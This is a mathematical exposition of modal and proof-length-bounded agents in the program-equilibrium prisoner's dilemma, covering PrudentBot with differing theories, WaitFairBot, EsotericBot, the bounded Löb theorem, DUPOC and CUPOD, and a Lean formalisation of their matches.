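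PrudentBot[T, V] cooperates with DefectBot only if T proves that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects if and only if T is consistent. V does not affect this, since any V that contains EA proves that DefectBot defects against itself. This gives a simple rule:

**PrudentBot[T₁, V₁] and PrudentBot[T₂, V₂] cooperate if and only if V₁ proves Con(T₂) and V₂ proves Con(T₁).**

If V₁ proves Con(T₂), then PrudentBot[T₂, V₂] passes the DefectBot test, and EA can check the proof that it does. When both agents pass, each acts like FairBot and cooperates if its T proves that the other does, so both cooperate by the shared-subtheory theorem. If one agent fails the test, its opponent defects. A Σ1-sound theory cannot prove that the opponent cooperates, so the agent that failed also defects.

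LaVictoire gave this condition in the online discussion of the preprint by Barasz and colleagues. A reader had asked whether two PrudentBots with theories of different strength would cooperate. LaVictoire first answered that they would, then corrected himself. The table applies the condition to his examples and to some pairs that include ZFC.

| T₁, V₁ | T₂, V₂ | Does V₁ prove Con(T₂)? | Does V₂ prove Con(T₁)? | Both play |
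|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA+1 | PA, PA+100 | yes | yes | C |
| PA, PA+1 | PA+1, PA+2 | no | yes | D |
| PA, PA+100 | PA+99, PA+1000 | yes | yes | C |
| PA, PA+1 | ZFC, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | no | yes | D |
| PA, PA+100 | ZFC, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | no | yes | D |
| PA, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | ZFC, ZFC + Con(ZFC) | yes | yes | C |

In the fourth row, each author has copied the original design and added one consistency axiom to their favourite theory. Each program cooperates with a copy of itself. The agent that uses ZFC can prove that the agent that uses PA would defect against DefectBot, but the PA agent cannot prove the same about the ZFC agent, and a failure on one side is enough for both to defect.

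### One strong theory can serve both agents

The last row of the table shows the fix. ZFC + Con(ZFC) proves that PA and ZFC are both consistent, so both agents can use it for the DefectBot test while keeping different theories for the cooperation test. The agents can also use different theories V for the DefectBot test, as long as each V is strong enough.

Barasz and colleagues similarly remark that using a much higher PA+n for the DefectBot test increases the range of opponents the agent could cooperate with. LaVictoire said he would submit a PrudentBot that uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+N, for some large N, for the DefectBot test. However, no PA+N is strong enough for an opponent that uses ZFC, since ZFC proves the axioms of every PA+N. Another reader suggested using ZFC with axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.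 Adding one such axiom to ZFC is enough to prove Con(ZFC). LaVictoire agreed that this would be better in practice, although the agent would no longer be modal.

Strengthening V does not make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot's safety depends only on the cooperation test. If V were inconsistent, every opponent would pass the DefectBot test and PrudentBot would become FairBot_T. It would get 2 points against CooperateBot instead of 3, but a defector could not exploit it. If V is consistent, it can prove "this program never returns C" only when that is true, because the sentence is Π1. So V only needs to be consistent, whereas T needs to be Σ1-sound.

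It therefore makes sense to choose a weak T and a strong V. A weak T is safer to rely on, and more opponents can prove it consistent. PrudentBot[EA, PA] cooperates with its copy without any added consistency axiom, since PA proves Con(EA). It does not cooperate with the original PrudentBot[PA, PA+1], because PA cannot prove Con(PA). PrudentBot[EA, PA+1] does cooperate with the original.

No choice of V works against every opponent. FairBot_V defects against DefectBot if and only if V is consistent, and V cannot prove its own consistency. So every PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that uses the same V.

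### Opponents that wait

A stronger V does not help against WaitFairBot, the family of FairBots with a precaution against inconsistency. For a number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with it. In symbols, with □^K for K boxes in a row and □ for □_PA:

[WaitFairBot_K(X) = C] ↔ ¬□^(K+1) ⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K ⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_K) = C]).

The precaution never actually stops WaitFairBot_K from cooperating, but it changes what other agents can prove.

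The precaution makes the DefectBot test easy. If PA+K is inconsistent, the precaution makes WaitFairBot_K defect. If PA+K is consistent, it does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so WaitFairBot_K also defects. PA can carry out this argument, so even the variant that uses PA for both tests would accept the result.

WaitFairBot_K fails the cooperation test. A PA-proof that it cooperates would also prove that PA+K is consistent, and PA cannot prove that for any K, including 0. PrudentBot therefore defects against every WaitFairBot_K, whatever V is.

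A stronger T lets PrudentBot cooperate with more WaitFairBots but prevents cooperation with some PrudentBots. PrudentBot[PA+n, V] can cooperate with WaitFairBot_K for every K below n, because PA+n proves that PA+K is consistent, but it still fails for K = n and above. Other PrudentBots will cooperate with it only if their V proves that PA+n is consistent, so the original PrudentBot, for instance, would defect against it.

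Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot has this problem when K is large enough. One can see why by computing the match level by level, counting □φ as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level.

1. The sentence □^(K+1) ⊥ is true at levels 0 to K. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects against everyone at those levels, just like DefectBot.
2. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its moves eventually stop changing as the level rises, a fact that Alex Mennen also uses in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. So from some level n onward, X defects against DefectBot.
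3. Choose K at least as large as n. X's move at level K depends only on lower levels, where WaitFairBot_K plays like DefectBot. X therefore defects against WaitFairBot_K at level K.
4. At any level above K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if X cooperated at every lower level from K upward. X defected at level K, so WaitFairBot_K never cooperates.

In the discussion, LaVictoire rejected cooperating whenever neither cooperation nor defection can be proved. Each WaitFairBot has a counterpart, WaitDefectBot, and a given modal agent cannot tell the two apart if both wait long enough, even though it should cooperate with WaitFairBot and defect against WaitDefectBot. Trusting unpredictable programs would also give programmers a reason to write unpredictable defectors.

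Another reader objected that PrudentBot would then defect against anyone sufficiently smarter than itself. LaVictoire replied that a smarter agent can avoid this by looking for proofs in weak theories before strong ones and acting as soon as it finds one. Simpler opponents can then predict its move against them, even if they cannot predict what it does against others.

### Hobson's agent with a weak and a strong theory

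PrudentBot's choice depends on what its opponent would do against DefectBot, in a match that is not taking place. In *Yet More Modal Combat*, Hobson worries that a real opponent might notice that a DefectBot has replaced the program it expected to meet, and respond to the anomaly instead of playing the game. His agent, EsotericBot, considers only the actual match. It cooperates when its strong theory S proves that the opponent cooperates but its weak theory W does not prove this. W proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so EsotericBot defects against it.

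EsotericBot can make the same mistake about FairBots. One commenter considers W = PA against FairBot_PA. PA cannot prove that the search in W fails, so FairBot_PA defects, and so does EsotericBot. The commenter who gave the general condition, that FairBot_T must prove W consistent, is surprised that EsotericBot refuses to cooperate with weaker FairBots, and suspects that the design goes too far in defecting against opponents who obviously cooperate.

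If W contains Q, EsotericBot does not cooperate even with a FairBot that meets this condition, because whenever the FairBot cooperates, W can prove that it does. With W = PA and S = PA+1, EsotericBot is a modal agent of rank 0, so the theorem about such agents also rules out mutual cooperation with FairBot_PA. Hobson notes that FairBot is the special case in which W proves nothing.

Two EsotericBots do better if they use the same weak theory W. If both use PA, they cooperate even when one has PA+1 as its strong theory and the other has ZFC, because PA+1 is already strong enough to prove that both searches in PA fail.

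Hobson also allows the weak theories to differ, and expects most sensible choices to work. But if one agent uses PA as its weak theory and the other uses ZFC, they defect against each other, whatever strong theories they use. To see this from the definitions, let p mean that the agent with W = PA cooperates, and let q mean that the agent with W = ZFC cooperates. Assume that all the theories are Σ1-sound and contain PA, and suppose p and q are both true.

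1. The first agent's strong theory proves q, and ZFC can check the proof.
2. ZFC proves that PA does not prove q. The sentence q implies that a search in ZFC fails, so a PA-proof of q would give a PA-proof of Con(PA). ZFC knows that PA is consistent, so it can rule this out.
3. ZFC therefore proves p, since both of the first agent's conditions for cooperating hold.
4. The second agent's weak theory has now proved that its opponent cooperates, so the second agent defects, and q is false.

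So they cannot both cooperate, and since neither agent is exploitable, both defect. A stronger S does not help, because the agent with W = ZFC treats the other as an easy target. PrudentBots with PA and ZFC can cooperate despite the difference by using a stronger theory for the DefectBot test, but two EsotericBots need weak theories of similar strength.

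## Limits on proof length, and differences between proof systems

A program that has to return a move cannot search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a bounded FairBot called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and its mirror image CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Each searches with a budget of k symbols:

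```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent plays C against me":
        return C
    else:
        return D

CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent plays D against me":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The limit on proof length is measured in symbols rather than lines, because a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long for any computer to store. The limit can determine an agent's move even in simple matches. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

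Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. When Critch asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two would do, around 95% guessed that both would run out of budget and defect.

### Why the theorem needs a parameter

Let S be the proof system the agents use, and write □_k φ for "φ has an S-proof of at most k symbols". Let φ be the statement that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. Their code ensures that S ⊢ □_k φ → φ. This resembles the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, except that the theorem's hypothesis places no limit on proof length.

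For a single fixed k, a bounded version of the theorem would be false. S can check every text of at most k symbols. If none of them proves φ, S proves ¬□_k φ, and therefore □_k φ → φ, for any such φ. For example, S proves □_k ⊥ → ⊥ for each k separately, but if S is consistent, it does not prove ⊥. Nor can it prove the single statement that □_k ⊥ → ⊥ holds *for all k*, because that statement is Con(S).

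The theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* requires one proof that covers every budget. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** If S ⊢ "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S ⊢ "for all k > k̂, p(k)".

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof S needs to verify another proof. Let E(n) be a length within which S can always prove that a given n-symbol proof is valid. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c · log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems, in which case any f that outgrows log k is sufficient.

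The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses functions g and h such that g outgrows log k, h outgrows E(g), and f outgrows h. Below, f, g and h stand for f(k), g(k) and h(k). Each line holds for all large enough k, and S proves it as a single statement about all such k.

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), by a diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable.
2. □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)). Combining proofs adds their lengths, and g + h plus a multiple of log k is less than f.
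3. □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k). This is D3 with lengths, and it holds because E(g) is less than h.
4. □_g ψ(k) → p(k), from lines 2 and 3 and the assumption.
5. ψ(k), from lines 1 and 4.
6. □_g ψ(k). The proof of line 5 is one fixed text for all large k, and filling in a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols.
7. p(k), from lines 4 and 6.

For two copies of DUPOC(k), take f(k) = k. The theorem gives a single proof, of some fixed length N, that they cooperate for every k above k̂. The resulting proof for a particular k has at most about 2N + log k symbols. Once k exceeds both this length and k̂, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Exchanging C and D in the argument shows that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large.

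Critch published the journal version as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

### Different code and different budgets

Two programmers who have not communicated will probably choose different budgets. Suppose DUPOC(1,000) meets DUPOC(n), where n has more than 1,000 binary digits and DUPOC(n)'s code writes them all out. Just stating that DUPOC(n) cooperates takes more than 1,000 symbols, so DUPOC(1,000) finds no proof and defects. If S is sound, DUPOC(n) cannot find a proof that DUPOC(1,000) cooperates, so it defects too.

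Critch's solution is to let an agent search further when its opponent's code is longer. For an increasing function G, an agent A_k is *G-fair* if, for every opponent X,

S ⊢ □_(k + G(length of X)) [X(A_k) = C] → [A_k(X) = C].

This is the half of FairBot's definition that produces cooperation, with a budget attached. A G-fair agent may also cooperate for other reasons.

**Theorem (robust cooperation of bounded agents).** Suppose k outgrows E(c · log k) for every constant c, and G grows fast enough. Then for any two G-fair agents A_k and B_k, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r.

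"Fast enough" means G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f is a function that grows more slowly than k but faster than E(c · log k). If E is linear, we can use f(k) = (log₂ k)², so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An agent with this G adds 7 million symbols to its budget against an opponent whose code has 1,000 symbols.

To prove the theorem, let p(k) be the statement "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k". A proof of p(k) with at most f(k) symbols can be applied to any particular m and n above k by adding a few multiples of log m and log n symbols. The resulting proof fits within both agents' extended budgets, so both cooperate. S can carry out this reasoning for all large k, so p(k) holds for all sufficiently large k by the bounded Löb theorem. The same proof covers every such pair of budgets, however much they differ.

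The agents do not need to share code, but their cooperation has to be easy to verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC defects against a cooperator whose "spaghetti code" it cannot analyse within its proof-length limit. A FairBot with unlimited search recognises every program that cooperates with it.

Searching through all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in k, but the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC with a good search method could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how much the two implementations could then differ.

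### Two proof systems

Both theorems assume that the agents use the same proof system, so they cover a DUPOC written in Python against one written in C++, but not an agent that uses PA against one that uses ZFC. There seems to be no published theorem about bounded agents that use different proof systems. Adding proof lengths to the shared-subtheory theorem shows what such a theorem would need.

Suppose agent 1 searches for proofs in S₁, agent 2 searches in S₂, and both have budget k. Suppose also that a shared theory S proves that any S-proof of ℓ symbols can be turned into an S₁-proof of at most t₁(ℓ) symbols and an S₂-proof of at most t₂(ℓ) symbols. Let A be the statement that agent 1 cooperates, and let B be the statement that agent 2 cooperates.

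1. If A ∧ B has an S-proof of ℓ symbols, then B has an S₁-proof of about t₁(ℓ) symbols and A has an S₂-proof of about t₂(ℓ).
2. If both lengths are at most k, both agents find their proofs and cooperate.
3. S therefore proves that a short enough S-proof of A ∧ B would make A ∧ B true. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves A ∧ B for all large k.

The shared proof must fit within each agent's budget after being translated into that agent's system. The theorem applies as long as the translation does not lengthen proofs too much. When E is linear, the longest S-proof that fits into k symbols after translation must grow faster than log k. It does if translation multiplies proof length by 50, or even squares it. If translation lengthens proofs exponentially, only S-proofs of about log k symbols fit, and the argument fails.

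Translating a PA-proof into ZFC should increase its length only modestly, because each line grows by a roughly constant factor. If the shared proof has a million symbols and its set-theoretic version is 50 times as long, a length limit of slightly over 1 million symbols is enough for the PA agent, and slightly over 50 million is enough for the ZFC agent.

Two proof systems for the same theory can differ more than this. Some systems lack the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Removing lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials, so an agent with such a system might need an impractically large budget to cooperate with one that uses lemmas. Notation also affects proof length. In the traditional notation for PA, the number 5 is SSSSS0, with one S for each unit. An agent that wrote numbers this way would need more than k symbols just to mention an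 opponent's budget of k, so Critch requires a system that can write k in about log k symbols.

### Shorter proofs in stronger theories

Gödel observed in 1936 that a stronger theory can have far shorter proofs of sentences that a weaker theory also proves. No computable function limits how much shorter they can be.

Statements about consistency can have much shorter proofs in one theory than in another. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no T-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con_PA(n) for each n by checking every text of that length. But Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that any PA proof of Con_PA(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so its proof of Con_PA(n) needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log n.

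This changes which opponents a FairBot can recognise as cooperative. Consider a program that checks all PA-proofs of up to n symbols and cooperates if none ends in a contradiction. This program always cooperates. FairBot_PA and FairBot_ZFC can both prove this with unlimited search, but only FairBot_ZFC can if proof length is limited to well below n^ε.

However, the speed-up does not necessarily help when the two FairBots meet. Their cooperation follows from their code and Löb's theorem, and this argument can be formalized about as easily in PA as in ZFC. The proof's length is a constant plus a multiple of log k, so a stronger theory can shorten it only a little. The PA agent also has to find a PA-proof within its own budget, however quickly the ZFC agent finishes.

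### A concrete system

Critch assumes that the proof system has certain properties, which in the 2022 paper include a linear E. Duclaux and colleagues instead define a particular system, PA with two extra constants for the actions C and D, and prove in Lean that it has the properties they need.

The bound on the work of checking proofs is a polynomial of degree 16 instead of a linear function. This still suffices, because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and k eventually outgrows every such power. However, k may have to be very large. Even with every constant set to 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is greater than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The degree is only an upper bound, so two DUPOCs may well cooperate with much smaller budgets, but the proof does not establish how small.

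The formalisation shows that a threshold exists but does not compute one. Several steps use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory, but does not bound the proof's length. Results that rely only on soundness, such as that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, hold at every budget.

Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two copies of DUPOC as an open problem. He proposes starting with a weak system and tabulating the smallest budgets at which particular pairs cooperate. His plan relies on a "repaired cooperation argument", which suggests that Critch's original proof needs correction. The outcomes in the Lean library use the same budget for both programs, so they do not check the theorem about G-fair agents with different budgets.

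The formal work uncovered a mistake in an example from Critch and colleagues, who say that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then the implication is also provable, because its first half, "I cooperate", is false, so DIMCID defects. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once k is large.

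The Lean library has grown to twelve programs since *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an earlier workshop version of the project. These programs form 78 pairings, and Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of consistency proofs.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that CUPOD's search fails, and CUPOD defects only if it can prove that DUPOC's search fails. The bounded Löb theorem does not settle this match, because neither program's success would make the other's search succeed.

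Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for their system with a symmetry argument:

1. Swapping the constants for C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping C and D in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code. The sentence "CUPOD plays C against DUPOC" becomes "DUPOC plays D against CUPOD".
3. DUPOC searches for a proof of the first sentence and CUPOD for a proof of the second, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
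4. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect although S had proved that it cooperates. S is sound, so both fail.
5. DUPOC therefore makes its default move, D, and CUPOD makes its default move, C.

This holds for every k, but it requires a system that treats C and D alike. Critch and colleagues had rejected a symmetry argument because swapping the letters in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. For example, if a system writes C as 0 and D as 1, swapping them invalidates most proofs, because 0 and 1 play different roles in arithmetic. One of the two sentences might then have a proof of exactly k symbols while the other needs k + 1.

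Duclaux and colleagues avoid this with an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. They include the axiom in both orders so that swapping the constants never adds a step to a proof. Programs also need names that change correctly under the swap. An ordinary code number would stay the same, so they build each program's name from a term that contains the two constants.

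The symmetry also requires equal budgets. One can use Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound to show that very unequal budgets change the result. Suppose both budgets are large, but CUPOD's is exponentially larger than DUPOC's. To cooperate, DUPOC would need a short proof that CUPOD's search fails. That would give a short proof of Con_S(n) for an enormous n, which the lower bound rules out, so DUPOC defects. CUPOD can confirm this by checking every text that DUPOC can search, so CUPOD defects too. If DUPOC has the exponentially larger budget, the same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that both cooperate.

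### Bounded PrudentBot

Critch and colleagues also asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define PrudentBot(k), which runs the cooperation test and the DefectBot test in the same system S, each with a proof-length limit of k symbols.

To pass DUPOC(k) on the DefectBot test, PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. DUPOC(k) does find no such proof, but a program cannot always prove within budget k that a search with budget k fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of AntiBot(k), which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a false statement. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it defects.

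For DUPOC(k), the difficulty is again consistency. If S had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, DUPOC(k) could prove that DefectBot cooperates. A few extra lines therefore turn a proof that DUPOC(k)'s search fails against DefectBot into a proof of Con_S(n), for n slightly below k. PrudentBot needs this proof to fit into about k symbols, so even 2n symbols would be too long. Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound of n^ε does not rule out such short proofs, and whether they exist is an open question.

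The table gives the moves for large k, with PrudentBot's first and its opponent's second. "The proof" is the proof, about a failed search, on which the outcome of the match depends.

| Opponent | If the proof does not fit within k | If the proof fits within k |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
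| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |

If S has no consistency proofs this short, the middle column is correct. Short consistency proofs would help PrudentBot cooperate with DUPOC, but would also help CUPOD prove that PrudentBot defects.

The same question affects DUPOC. One program in the library cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k). This program always cooperates with DUPOC(k), but only because its search for such a proof fails. If DUPOC(k) cannot prove within its own budget that this search fails, it defects even though the program cooperates.

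Duclaux and colleagues remark that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. This is because they fix one system for all their agents. A programmer could instead keep the original PrudentBot's two theories and give both searches budget k. A single fixed proof in PA+1 then shows that a DUPOC based on PA defects against DefectBot at every budget. Specialising this proof to a given k takes a multiple of log k symbols, and PA can prove that the result fits within the budget. By the bounded Löb theorem, this PrudentBot and DUPOC(k) cooperate for large k. A proof of the same fact in PA alone takes at least about k^ε symbols, so Gödel's speed-up is useful here.

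A larger budget for the DefectBot test also works if both agents use PA, but the budget would have to be exponential in k if PrudentBot checks every text. PA can prove that DUPOC(k) passes this test without proving its own consistency. Either DUPOC's search fails and the check confirms the failure, or the search succeeds, in which case PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that DUPOC defects.

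That shortcut does not work against a DUPOC that uses ZFC, because a contradiction in ZFC would not make PA inconsistent. PrudentBot could still check every text within its opponent's budget, but the opponent would have to prove in ZFC that the check succeeds. To do so, it would again have to prove that ZFC has no contradiction of about k symbols, which takes a proof of about k symbols. If PrudentBot uses ZFC + Con(ZFC) for the DefectBot test instead, the proof is short, and the two cooperate once their budgets also cover the translation from PA.
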